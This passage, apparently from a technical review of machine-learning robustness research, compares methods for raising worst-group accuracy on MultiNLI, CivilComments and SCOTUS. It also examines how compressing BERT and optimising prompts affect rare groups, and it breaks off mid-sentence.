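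| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4% | 67.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 82.0% | 68.0% | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 80.8% | 70.2% | 92.5% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice achieves about half of group DRO's gain on MultiNLI and nearly all of it on CivilComments. The contents of the error sets help explain the difference.

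On MultiNLI, neutral hypotheses with negation made up about 1% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set, which contained 67.1% of the group. The first model must therefore have misclassified about 30% of all training examples. Most of the repeated examples were difficult for some other reason or had wrong labels. Repeating the whole error set six times raises the neutral group's share of the data only from 1.0% to about 1.7%, and average accuracy falls by nearly four points.

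Liu and colleagues also list the accuracy of ordinary training on each MultiNLI group:

| Label | Without negation | With negation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 77.0% | 94.5% | +17.5 points |
| Entailment | 86.1% | 80.4% | −5.7 points |
| Neutral | 81.8% | 67.9% | −13.9 points |

The differences have the same signs as those in Chen and colleagues' figures for a model trained with Just Train Twice, but are about twice as large. Contradictions without negation are now the second-weakest group, as Sagawa and colleagues had expected. This is strong evidence that ordinary training teaches a model to treat negation words as an indication of contradiction.

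On CivilComments, the error set was almost the same as the toxic class. It contained about 97% of the toxic comments that mention any given identity and very few non-toxic ones. Its size, calculated in the same way, was about 11% of the training data, the same share as toxic comments. The first model had evidently classified almost every comment as non-toxic. Repeating its errors six times therefore gave toxic comments, in effect, six times their normal weight, which raises their share from 11% to about 43%.

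Just Train Twice balanced the classes on CivilComments, although it wasn't designed to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simple label balancing matches group DRO on this dataset. Group DRO also seems to benefit little from including identity in its groups. It cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues used the simpler four-group scheme, based on mentions of any identity. Koh and colleagues had used only mentions of Black people as the attribute, and worst-group accuracy differed by 0.3 points between the two versions.

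The method also depends on a first model that makes enough errors. *UNMASK* leaves it out of the CivilComments comparison because the paper's ordinarily trained BERT got only about 3% of examples wrong. On MultiNLI, the method showed no clear benefit in the same paper, with a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% compared with 62.1% for ordinary training.

Just Train Twice still needs group labels in a smaller validation set, which researchers use to choose the settings. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% when they chose the settings by accuracy on the worst validation group, but 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy. About 120 labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9%, while half as many gave 76.0%.

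### Balancing the classes

Class balancing requires only the ordinary labels. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that simple methods such as class balancing and group balancing can compete with more elaborate ones. MultiNLI's three labels are already equally common, so they don't need balancing. On CivilComments, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy to 68.2% in Koh and colleagues' experiment, but results depend heavily on how the classes are balanced and how long the model is trained.

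There are three common ways to balance the classes. In CivilComments, which has 7.8 non-toxic comments for every toxic one, they work as follows:

- Subsetting removes non-toxic comments at random until both classes are equally large. This discards 87% of them.
- Upsampling keeps all comments but draws each toxic one 7.8 times as often.
- Upweighting also keeps all comments and multiplies the loss of each toxic one by 7.8.

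*The Group Robustness is in the Details* reports that when BERT was trained on CivilComments for 20 passes through the data with upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. The researchers believe the model memorised the toxic comments it was trained on so often, especially those in the smaller of the two toxic groups. Stopping training at the right moment appears to prevent the drop.

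A related explanation comes from Sagawa and colleagues' argument about group DRO. Once a model fits its training data almost perfectly, multiplying a loss near zero by 7.8 has little effect, so the weights help less. Subsetting avoids this problem because it removes the surplus non-toxic comments, which keeps the data balanced however long training lasts.

A mixture of subsetting and upsampling removes non-toxic comments until three remain for every toxic one, then draws each toxic comment three times as often as each non-toxic one. This keeps three times as many non-toxic comments as subsetting does and repeats the toxic ones less than upsampling does. The mixture reached 77.6% worst-group accuracy, the highest of the methods compared.

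That score is for the four-group version of CivilComments, so it is not comparable with the figures near 70% for the 16 overlapping groups. On the same four groups, Gee and colleagues' ordinarily trained BERT scored 52.2%. The two teams trained their models differently, but the 25-point gap suggests that balancing can remove much of the failure on the worst group without any information about identities. Choosing the three-to-one ratio did not require group labels either, because selecting by accuracy on the worse of the two classes led to the same ratio as selecting by accuracy on the worst group.

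### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier based on BERT turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, from which the output layer calculates the answer. For two possible answers, this layer has 1,538 of the model's 109 million parameters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2022 that ordinary training often produces good embeddings and that the main fault is in how the output layer weighs them. Their method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only this layer, using data in which all groups are the same size. This data needs group labels but can be much smaller than the original training set. With this method, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on CivilComments.

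*UNMASK* (2026) combines this method with an automatic search for cues, so no one has to label groups by hand. A language model reads examples and writes short programs that test for surface patterns, such as negation words in the hypothesis. Statistical tests then select the patterns that are reliably linked to a label. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to ten.

A language model rewrites examples to remove one of these patterns while keeping the correct label, so that researchers can test whether a classifier relies on it. For example, if the premise says that the committee approved the plan, "The committee never approved the plan" could become "The committee rejected the plan". Removing negation lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa on six.

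This is more direct evidence of reliance than a group score, although the rewriting is imperfect. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 rewritten MultiNLI examples kept their label. The program also removes patterns together when they occur in the same text, so the effect of negation alone may be smaller than 7.9 points. Of the ten patterns, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had the strongest link to a label, but neither model measurably relied on it. This test had only 27 examples, so it could have missed a modest effect.

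The patterns then define the groups for retraining. SCER, a method by Park and colleagues, trains the whole model with a loss that emphasises the worst group and regularises the embedding directions linked to the cue. The table below gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Method | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
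| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 71.3% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer only | 37.9% | 70.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole model, same groups | 68.6% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| SCER | 73.9% | 77.0% | 67.1% | 67.6% |

Last-layer retraining gives the best scores on CivilComments, but on MultiNLI it makes BERT much worse and leaves RoBERTa about the same. The worst MultiNLI group has only 87 test examples, so most differences between the other methods are uncertain. But BERT's drop from 54 correct answers to 33 is too large to be due to chance.

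The researchers' explanation is that the cues in MultiNLI involve all three labels and are spread through the model in a way that a new output layer cannot correct. This fits the finding that the same groups helped BERT when all its parameters could change. But part of the failure may come from the retraining procedure. When the researchers used another standard way of fitting the last layer, BERT's average accuracy on MultiNLI was 52%, 72% and 80% in three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed near 87%. BERT's score of 37.9% is therefore weak evidence against last-layer retraining in general.

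Much of the gain on CivilComments probably comes from class balancing. Making the groups for every combination of label and pattern equal in size also equalizes the number of toxic and non-toxic comments. To test whether the choice of patterns matters, the researchers formed groups from the ten words most strongly linked to a label. All ten were insults, and none referred to an identity, but worst-group accuracy still rose from 59.0% to 64.8%, with large differences between runs. A stricter statistical selection of single words gave 68.2%, the same as Koh and colleagues' class balancing. The patterns found by the language model, which cover six of the eight identities, added 3.7 points to that.

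### Which methods need group labels

A method that needs group labels is less useful in practice, because a team can label groups only if it already suspects a particular cue.

| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every example | Yes |
| Group balancing | Every example | Yes |
| Just Train Twice | None | Yes |
| Class balancing | None | Helpful, but class labels can be enough |
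| Last-layer retraining | Only the smaller retraining set | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining with *UNMASK* | None by hand | Programs can supply them |

Group DRO can raise the worst group's score even when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs in which women are more often blond than men. They replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones. Group DRO still reached 78.9% on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ordinary training. But the attribute has to be at least related to the cue. In Paranjape and colleagues' experiment, training on MultiNLI's negation groups did not improve the score of the group defined by word overlap.

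### No clear winner on SCOTUS

Chalkidis and colleagues compared several methods on Supreme Court opinions. Besides group DRO, they tried the following:

- Group sampling draws equally many cases from every group and otherwise trains in the ordinary way.
- V-REx adds a penalty for differences between the groups' losses.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a model if different groups would need different output layers.
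- Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to detect the attribute in the model's internal representation, and penalises the model when it succeeds.

The groups are defined by the attribute alone, without the issue area, and the score is macro-F1:

| Method | Direction, mean | Direction, worst | Respondent type, mean | Respondent type, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.1 | 76.6 | 75.1 | 70.8 |
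| Group sampling | 77.1 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 70.9 |
| Group DRO | 77.1 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 71.6 |
| V-REx | 78.2 | 77.1 | 73.8 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Adversarial removal | 41.0 | 40.3 | 56.9 | 53.1 |

V-REx scores highest on the worse of the two directions, but only half a point above ordinary training. Chalkidis and colleagues' separate breakdown by direction gives ordinary training 76.2 instead of 76.6, a discrepancy almost as large as V-REx's lead. Such differences mean even less because some areas have few test cases, and getting one of the three liberal privacy decisions wrong can lower the score by 1.8 points. All the methods except adversarial removal score within 1.7 points of each other.

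Chalkidis and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind succeed in controlled experiments but fail under realistic conditions, where groups and labels are unevenly represented and their proportions change over time. Their own data give little support to this explanation for decision direction. Liberal and conservative cases are almost equally common in training, and the mix of issue areas changed little between training and test cases. Their measure of this change is 0.04 and 0.05 for the two directions, compared with around 0.3 for some groups in their European data. They also found that such changes did not generally coincide with low scores.

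These methods also work on other datasets with uneven groups. MultiNLI's largest group is 44 times the size of its smallest, yet group DRO still brought a large gain. Several methods work on CivilComments, a set of real comments with a strong class imbalance.

The choice of groups is a more likely reason. The issue areas in SCOTUS are very uneven, but group DRO by direction can only shift weight between liberal and conservative cases. It cannot give more weight to the 95 privacy cases without also giving more to hundreds of criminal ones. The two directions also had similar scores to begin with, so it had little to correct. A fair test of the methods would need groups that combine issue area and direction, but the data have too few privacy or attorneys cases for that.

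Later cases may still raise new questions within the same issue area, and group DRO protects only against changes in the proportions of groups. Splitting the cases at random instead of by date would show how much this change over time matters.

Adversarial removal is the only method with a clear effect, and it nearly halves the score for both directions, leaving them similar but poor. Because a decision's direction is defined partly by its issue area, removing information about one may damage information about the other. But that link is weak, and accuracy also falls sharply for respondent type, so unstable training probably contributes. A model can make the second classifier fail by scrambling its own representation, which also destroys information that the main task needs.

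### Working back from a gain to its cause

On CivilComments, the elaborate methods improve only slightly on class balancing. Worst-group accuracy on the 16 groups was 56% to 59% for ordinary training, 68.2% for class balancing, 69.3% for Just Train Twice, 69.9% for group DRO, and 70.1% and 71.8% for the two versions of last-layer retraining with BERT. Class imbalance therefore caused most of the original failure. This also explains why retraining the last layer is enough, since a model that can distinguish toxic comments but labels too few of them "toxic" mainly needs a different threshold.

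Class imbalance cannot explain the low worst-group score on MultiNLI, so group DRO's 12-point gain suggests that the cause is the negation cue or the small size of the groups. Size is the weaker explanation, because ordinary training does much better on entailments with negation, which are even rarer. Giving all groups equal weight did not help, but more pretraining did. After ordinary training, RoBERTa scored nine points higher than BERT on MultiNLI but three points lower on CivilComments. Better knowledge of language can help a model compare two sentences, but it does not correct the shortage of toxic comments in the CivilComments training data.

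A change in the worst-group score does not prove whether a model still relies on a cue. *UNMASK* measured how much removing such cues from the text changed BERT's answers, before and after retraining. Last-layer retraining reduced this effect by 62%, apparently on MultiNLI, where the same method lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Retraining the whole model reduced the effect by the same amount but raised worst-group accuracy to 68.6%. Part of the reduction in the effect after last-layer retraining may only mean that the model had become less certain of all its answers.

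CivilComments is a similar case. The researchers trained BERT together with a small model that receives only the patterns as input, so that BERT would be less likely to learn them. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with the patterns found by the language model and 69.3% with only insults. But for each of the eight identities, the lower-scoring version was more accurate on non-toxic comments, especially those about Black and LGBTQ people, and less accurate on toxic ones. It probably relied less on identity words, which help a model catch toxic comments, and it scored lower because the worst group consisted of such comments.

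## Shrinking BERT: one experiment on all three datasets

Large models are expensive to run, so companies often use a compressed version that needs less memory or computing time. Developers usually check that average accuracy has barely changed, but accuracy can still drop for small groups. In a paper presented in December 2023, Gee and colleagues compressed BERT in 18 ways and measured worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, CivilComments and SCOTUS.

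### Four ways to compress a model

The 18 settings belong to four families:

- Knowledge distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. This family has seven models, with 4 to 67 million parameters, compared with 109 million for the standard BERT-Base.
- Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Gee and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of BERT's attention heads, the units that relate the words of a text to each other, and trained the rest further. Even without 80% of its heads, BERT keeps 87 million parameters.
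- Quantisation stores numbers less precisely, in 8 bits instead of 32. Dynamic and static quantisation round the weights after training, while quantisation-aware training imitates the rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it.
- Vocabulary transfer replaces BERT's list of word pieces with one fitted to the dataset. The four lists range from the original length, which saves no memory, to a quarter of it.

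Four of the seven "distilled" models, BERT-Medium to BERT-Tiny, were probably trained without a teacher model. They come from *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019) and, according to Hugging Face's *BERT Miniatures*, follow BERT's standard recipe at a smaller size. A larger model can supply the labels for fine-tuning, but Gee and colleagues used the datasets' own labels, so these four models' scores mainly show the effect of size.

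Every model was trained in the ordinary way with early stopping, using five passes through the data for MultiNLI and CivilComments and 20 for SCOTUS. All models used the same learning rate on a given dataset, so some of the small ones might have done better with a different rate. Each score is the mean of five runs with different random seeds.

### Opposite trends

The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for BERT-Base and 11 of the 18 settings:

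| Model | Size (MB) | MultiNLI | CivilComments | SCOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 438 | 82.6 / 64.1 | 93.0 / 52.2 | 82.6 / 50.4 |
| BERT-Medium | 166 | 79.0 / 55.5 | 92.7 / 55.0 | 80.5 / 38.2 |
| BERT-Small | 115 | 75.9 / 47.4 | 92.7 / 55.4 | 79.1 / 40.8 |
| BERT-Mini | 45 | 72.6 / 40.5 | 92.6 / 56.5 | 75.1 / 0 |
| BERT-Tiny | 18 | 64.9 / 19.3 | 92.0 / 54.3 | 63.0 / 0 |
| DistilBERT | 268 | 80.1 / 58.4 | 92.9 / 50.4 | 81.0 / 46.4 |
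| TinyBERT-6 | 268 | 85.3 / 72.7 | 92.8 / 52.7 | 77.6 / 29.8 |
| 20% of heads removed | 416 | 82.1 / 61.2 | 92.8 / 56.6 | 81.8 / 44.0 |
| 80% of heads removed | 347 | 78.8 / 52.6 | 92.8 / 52.9 | 79.9 / 33.3 |
| Dynamic quantisation | 181 | 76.7 / 58.5 | 92.5 / 37.0 | 72.4 / 3.3 |
| Quantisation-aware training | 183 | 79.4 / 57.3 | 92.5 / 60.2 | 80.2 / 43.2 |
| Quarter-size vocabulary | 368 | 81.3 / 63.9 | 92.9 / 52.1 | 81.4 / 40.4 |

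Compression lowered worst-group accuracy in 16 of the 18 settings on MultiNLI and in 17 on SCOTUS, but raised it in 11 on CivilComments. Even BERT-Tiny, with 4% of BERT-Base's parameters, had worst-group accuracy two points higher than BERT-Base on CivilComments.

### Smaller models rely more on negation words

From BERT-Base to BERT-Tiny, average accuracy on MultiNLI falls by 18 points and worst-group accuracy falls by 45, to 19.3%. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Difficulty alone would only bring accuracy down to about that level, so BERT-Tiny must be systematically wrong on this group, as it would be if it answered "contradiction" whenever the input contained a negation word.

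The versions of MultiNLI with only two labels support this reading. The table shows worst-group accuracy, along with how well a negation word predicts the label in the training data:

| Labels | Hypotheses with a listed word | BERT-Base | BERT-Mini | BERT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction and entailment | 88% contradiction | 85.2% | 70.5% | 64.2% |
| Entailment and neutral | 57% neutral | 84.5% | 80.4% | 68.4% |
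| Contradiction and neutral | 85% contradiction | 67.8% | 42.5% | 14.1% |

Negation words are a poor cue for choosing between entailment and neutral, and BERT-Mini loses only four points there. Choosing between contradiction and neutral is hardest for every model, and BERT-Tiny gets 14%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Negation words are just as strong a cue for choosing between contradiction and entailment, but there the premise can outweigh them.

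Gee and colleagues created these versions to test whether compression does less harm when a model has fewer groups to learn. Each version has four groups instead of six, yet worst-group accuracy still mostly falls as the model shrinks. They conclude that the number of groups matters less than expected. Results differ widely between the three versions, which suggests that the particular labels the model has to tell apart matter more.

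Compressed models also do worse on other MultiNLI cues. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested several on HANS, the set of template sentences in which word overlap is misleading:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 60% of weights removed | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% |
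| Six-layer model without distillation | 81.6% | 52.2% |

Compressed models that lose one to three points of accuracy on MultiNLI lose seven to nine on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Du and colleagues suspect that distillation adds to the problem, but DistilBERT scores only one point below a model of the same size trained without distillation, so size seems to matter more. They also compared accuracy on the MultiNLI examples that Gururangan and colleagues had classified as easy or hard. Accuracy was 16 points lower on the hard examples with 40% of the weights removed and 23 points lower with 85% removed.

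However, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that larger BERT models did better than small ones on MultiNLI's worst group only if the models were pretrained.

### The TinyBERT-6 anomaly

TinyBERT-6 is an exception to the pattern on MultiNLI. It has 67 million parameters, yet it beats BERT-Base by nearly three points on average and nearly nine on the worst group. To find out why, Gee and colleagues repeated its distillation on Wikipedia text. Their copy reached 77.8% on average and 54.0% on the worst group. They suspect that the published version had already been trained on MultiNLI.

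If so, its score is not a fair test result. About 95% of the pairs in Gee and colleagues' test set come from MultiNLI's official training data, so TinyBERT-6 may have been trained on them. The copy used a different batch size because of memory limits, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of almost 19 points on the worst group.

The scores of the smaller TinyBERT-4 also look suspicious. It has only 14 million parameters but scored 80.6% on average and 57.7% on the worst group, slightly above BERT-Medium, which has 41 million. Gee and colleagues did not run the same check on it.

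They compare TinyBERT-6 with DistilBERT, which is the same size, to argue that the compression method matters as well as the size. The suspected earlier training undermines this comparison on MultiNLI. The quantised models are better evidence, because they are almost the same size but differ by up to 25 points on CivilComments.

### Does a smaller model overfit less on CivilComments?

Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT-Base overfits CivilComments. A smaller model has less room to memorise its training examples, so compression would act as regularisation and help the model learn rules that work for all groups.

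This has a precedent in image classification. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reported a worst-group error on Waterbirds of 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image. But as Pham and colleagues point out, those models were trained with extra weight on minority groups. With ordinary training, which Gee and colleagues used, the worst-group error was high at every size.

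Another explanation is that compression changes how readily a model labels comments toxic. The worst group consists of toxic comments, so a model that labels more comments toxic will score higher on it even if it is no better at distinguishing toxic comments from the rest.

The published scores allow a rough test. The test set has 118,558 harmless comments and 15,224 toxic ones. If accuracy on both toxic groups is close to the worst-group accuracy (WGA), accuracy on the harmless comments is about

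$$\frac{133{,}782 \times \text{average accuracy} \;-\; 15{,}224 \times \text{WGA}}{118{,}558}$$

This gives the following estimates:

| Model | Average accuracy | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 93.0% | 7,300 | 2,100 |
| 20% of heads removed | 92.8% | 6,600 | 3,000 |
| BERT-Tiny | 92.0% | 7,000 | 3,700 |
| Dynamic quantisation | 92.5% | 9,600 | 500 |
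| Quantisation-aware training | 92.5% | 6,100 | 4,000 |

The two quantised models make almost the same number of errors. The one trained with quantisation-aware training catches about 3,500 more toxic comments and wrongly flags about 3,500 more harmless ones, so the 23-point difference in worst-group accuracy comes mostly from how readily each model flags comments as toxic. BERT-Tiny catches about 300 more toxic comments than BERT-Base but wrongly flags about 1,500 more harmless ones. If the models do better on toxic comments that mention no identity than on those that mention one, they miss fewer toxic comments and flag more comments than the table shows.

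Even without these estimates, we can tell that none of the 11 compressed models that beat BERT-Base on the worst group improved on every group. All 11 have a lower average accuracy than BERT-Base, and the average can't fall unless accuracy falls in at least one group. Gee and colleagues' remark that compression may improve performance "across all subgroups" therefore does not fit their own CivilComments scores.

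The pruning results also fit poorly with the regularisation account. Removing 20% of the heads, which is only 5% of the parameters, raised worst-group accuracy by 4.4 points, while removing 80% of the heads raised it by 0.7. If the gain came from having fewer parameters, the heavily pruned model should have gained more, unless it had become too small to learn the task. The lightly pruned model also had extra training after pruning, which could explain part of its gain.

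*The Group Robustness is in the Details* independently tests the same five sizes, from BERT-Tiny to BERT-Base. Without class balancing, larger models did no better than smaller ones on CivilComments' worst group, and sometimes did worse. With a suitable form of balancing, they generally did better. Because the small models' advantage disappears when the classes have equal weight, it probably came from the class imbalance.

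Overfitting may still play a part. Even with balancing, worst-group accuracy dropped slightly once the models were large enough to classify every training comment correctly. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that has memorised its toxic training comments may recognise fewer new ones and predict "non-toxic" too often. Adjusting each model's threshold until all models flag the same number of comments could help separate them. If the small models still did better on the toxic comments, regularisation would be the more likely reason.

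### When the smallest models score zero on SCOTUS

BERT-Mini, BERT-Tiny and TinyBERT-4 score zero on the worst SCOTUS group in all five runs. Gee and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum size to learn the minority groups, and they describe the three as having fewer than six layers. But BERT-Small has only four layers and scores 40.8%. Total size fits these results better, since the three have at most 14 million parameters and BERT-Small has 29 million.

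Class imbalance is a likely cause. A model that never answered "attorneys" would score zero on two groups but get only ten of the 931 test cases wrong. Small models may not learn the rarest issue areas from fewer than a hundred examples each.

Smaller differences on SCOTUS mean little, because the smallest groups have only a few test cases. Worst-group accuracy for the four vocabulary sizes, from largest to smallest, is 42.5%, 36.1%, 51.0% and 40.4%, with no trend. Average accuracy differs by about one point.

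### Rare groups in compressed image models

Earlier work on images had led researchers to expect compression to harm rare groups. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed 90% of the weights from a classifier with 1,000 image classes. Average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The losses were more concentrated than the gains, so they wrote that compression "cannibalizes" a few classes to preserve overall accuracy.

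A second study, by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, used celebrity photographs, which a model had to sort into blond and not blond. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data, compared with 14% for blond women. Removing 95% of the weights changed the error rates as follows:

| Group | Before pruning | After pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
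| Blond men | 62.7% | 67.9% | +5.3 points |
| Blond women | 19.1% | 26.8% | +7.7 points |
| Men who are not blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | +0.5 points |
| Women who are not blond | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 points |

The study concludes that compression reduces accuracy on rare attributes, emphasising that errors on non-blond men rose by half. In percentage points, however, that was the second-smallest change, and the rarest group, blond men, lost less accuracy than blond women. Accuracy fell mainly on the rare label, "blond", for both sexes. Dynamic quantisation had a similar effect on CivilComments, where the model missed more comments with the rare label, "toxic". Pruning BERT had the opposite effect there, so compression does not always push a model towards the common label.

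Pruning may reduce accuracy on some examples because they are hard, whether or not they are rare. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, trained BERT on SNLI 30 times with each pruning method and 30 times without pruning, then compared the most frequent answers to each test pair. Removing half the weights changed the answer for 5% to 26% of the pairs, depending on the method, and accuracy fell much more on these pairs than on the whole test set. The larger drop is partly a result of selecting pairs whose answers had changed. But in two collections of documents, the affected texts came from both common and rare topics and tended to be longer and harder to read.

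### Compressed large language models

Recent work on larger models mostly measures bias in their answers instead of accuracy on groups of labelled examples, but stable averages hide changes there too. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, the overall score hardly changed under one form of 3-bit quantisation, although a Llama model's preference for the stereotype rose by about six points for men and fell by about four for women.

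*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a similar result by Hua and colleagues, who tested 50 quantised models. Overall bias scores changed by less than 2%, while differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%.

Compression does not always do the most harm to accuracy on rare material. Wu and colleagues tested models on well-known and obscure facts. Accuracy remained higher on the well-known facts, but on the main dataset, compression usually reduced it by a larger proportion for those facts than for obscure ones. This comparison makes the loss on obscure facts look somewhat smaller, because the models got few of them right to begin with and a few lucky guesses make a large proportional difference.

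The direction of the effect also varies with the setting. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that quantisation harms fairness, but its results are uneven. One measure is the gap between groups in how often a model predicts a favourable outcome. For one Llama model, this gap was 6.1 before quantisation, 13.8 after one method reduced the weights to 8 bits, and 0.2 after the same method reduced them further, to 4 bits.

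*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons in which pruning large language models was riskier than quantising them. Gee and colleagues mostly found the opposite on CivilComments and SCOTUS. Dynamic and static quantisation did worse than removing attention heads, even 80% of them, although a separate model with 80% of its individual weights removed scored zero on the worst SCOTUS group. Further training may explain the difference. Gee and colleagues trained BERT again after removing heads but not after dynamic or static quantisation, whereas developers often prune large language models without retraining them. When BERT could adapt to the rounding during training, its worst-group accuracy was 23 points higher on CivilComments and 40 points higher on SCOTUS than with dynamic quantisation.

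Developers can also include fairness in the compression itself. *Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025) changed how a 4-bit method rounds each weight, adding a penalty for differences in how the model treats demographic groups. The compressed models showed less bias than the originals and kept at least 90% of their accuracy on standard tests.

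## Prompted language models: what a worst-group gain measures

Researchers fine-tuned nearly all the models described so far on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model can also attempt these tasks from a written instruction (a prompt), with no change to its parameters. A low score on a group then needs a different explanation. BERT learned from MultiNLI's training data that "never" usually comes with the answer "contradiction", but a prompted model has had no training aimed at fitting that pattern.

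A prompted language model's pretraining text may still include MultiNLI, CivilComments and the Supreme Court's opinions, with or without their labels, because all three have been on the internet for years.

Pretraining can also supply cues. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open-weight models produce sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Switching off some of the models' attention units largely restored the right preference, and the researchers traced the bias to pretraining. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer with and without a negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

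Prompted language models overlook negation, whereas BERT relies on it too heavily as a sign of contradiction. On MultiNLI, a model that overlooked "never" would mistake some contradictions for entailments. Its weakest group could then be contradictions with negation, the group on which BERT does best.

Examples in a prompt can also introduce misleading patterns. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) described two communities with the same proportion of good behaviour to nine models, including GPT-5.2. Most of the models tended to prefer the community with more statements about it.

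Prompting also removes the effect of the training set's class imbalance, which leads a model fine-tuned on CivilComments to favour "non-toxic". A prompted model's tendency to answer "toxic" depends instead on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

### Thirty-six prompts for one model

In November 2026, Marchenko and Somov examined attempts to raise the worst group's score by rewriting the prompt. Prompt optimisers automate this by having a language model propose new prompts, testing them on labelled examples and keeping those that work best. Researchers usually report how much the best new prompt improves on the starting prompt.

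The main model in the study was Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the candidate prompts for several optimisers. Marchenko and Somov also made eleven one-line edits to the starting prompt that changed only its rule for doubtful cases. On CivilComments, the original rule was "When unsure, prefer 0 (non-toxic) unless clear abusive intent". One edit told the model to prefer "toxic" when unsure, and eight others set a minimum probability for answering "toxic", from 20% to 90%. The edits show how much changing the strictness alone can achieve.

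| | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the comment toxic? | Does the hypothesis contradict the premise? |
| Groups | 8 identities | 10 genres |
| Test examples per group and label | 200 | 250 |
| Optimised prompts | 25 | 22 |
| One-line edits | 11 | 11 |
| Weakest group with the starting prompt | White people, 66.5% | *Verbatim*, 83.8% |

These groups differ from the standard ones. In CivilComments, each comment belongs only to the group for the first identity it mentions, so the groups do not overlap. In MultiNLI, the groups are genres, such as fiction or the language magazine *Verbatim*, so the results do not show whether Gemma relies on negation words. Every group has the same number of examples for each label, so none has the sampling problems of SCOTUS's tiny groups.

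The score of a prompt S on group g is its balanced accuracy, and the worst-group score W is the lowest of these:

$$\text{BA}_g(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{TPR}_g(S) + \text{TNR}_g(S)\big], \qquad W(S) = \min_g\ \text{BA}_g(S)$$

On CivilComments, TPR is the share of toxic comments that the model marks as toxic, and TNR is the share of non-toxic comments that it marks as non-toxic. On MultiNLI, TPR is the share of contradictions that the model marks as contradictions, and TNR is the share of other examples that it marks as not contradictions.

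### How chance produces a gain

If S₀ is the starting prompt and a team tries N others, the gain it reports is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\max} = \max_{i \le N}\Big[\min_g \widehat{\text{BA}}_g(S_i) - \min_g \widehat{\text{BA}}_g(S_0)\Big]$$

The hats mark estimates from a limited number of test examples. Taking the maximum favours prompts that scored well by chance on this test. Taking the minimum adds noise, because each group contains only part of the test set and a different group may score lowest each time.

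An invented example shows both effects. Suppose the starting prompt and ten new ones all have a true balanced accuracy of 70% on each of two groups. Each measured group score is either 67% or 73%, with equal probability and independently of the others.

| | Both groups together | Worse group only |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the starting prompt | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| Average score of the best of ten new prompts | 72.8% | 72.7% |
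| Apparent gain | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |

The worse group scores 73% only if both groups do, which happens a quarter of the time, so the worse group's score averages 68.5% for a single prompt. With ten new prompts, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets 73% on both groups. The best prompt therefore seems to raise the worse group's score by more than four points, even though nothing has improved.

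Marchenko and Somov compare each reported gain with a chance baseline, the average gain of the best of N prompts when none is truly better than the starting prompt:

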